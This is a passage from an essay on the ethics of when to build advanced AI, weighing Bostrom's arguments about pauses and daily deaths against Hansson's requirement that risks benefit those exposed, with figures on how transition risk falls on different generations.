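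A badly organised delay could increase the danger. Bostrom warns that development might move to less careful companies or secret military programmes. Hardware might also keep improving during a pause, allowing AI to advance suddenly afterwards. And if a pause came too early, people might refuse another one when it mattered more. These are reasons to compare AI now with a delay that governments could realistically enforce, but they don't show that a permanent ban is the only alternative.

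### Who bears the risk of the transition

Even if AI lowers the total risk, it may raise the risk for the people nearest to the transition while lowering it for those born later. In the break-even example, a child born just before the transition faces about a 5.4% risk of existential catastrophe over 80 years, compared with 1.6% without AI. Someone born a century after a successful transition faces 0.4%.

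The people who build AI would usually face the transition too, unlike a generation that buries nuclear waste and dies before it leaks. That weakens the complaint that they are passing the danger on to others, but children would still have no say in the decision to build AI, and neither would people born between that decision and the transition.

AI could compensate the child in other ways. A person with 70 years left who faces a 5% chance of dying in the transition would need almost four more years of life from a successful one to break even:

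70 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 73.7

If advanced AI cured most diseases, the gain could be far larger. AI could then satisfy Hansson's requirement that a risk should work to the advantage of the people exposed to it, even though it had raised their risk of extinction. But the benefit would have to reach those same people, because safety for people born in 2400 can't make up for a risk to a child born in 2030.

The advantage also depends on the alternative. If a ten-year delay would give the same child the same medicine at a lower risk, an immediate launch mainly benefits people who would die during the delay. Their interests are serious, since Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, or about 620 million over ten years. He points out that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable people do. Giving priority to the worst off, he adds, strengthens the case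 for speed. Fairness among the living can therefore favour an earlier launch than fairness to later generations would.

Hansson's rule requires more than a lower total risk. The people exposed, including children and those born soon afterwards, would have to expect to be better off than under a realistic delay, and they would have to get a fair share of the gains. There should also be evidence that AI would reduce the other risks, because an unsupported hope does little for the people exposed.
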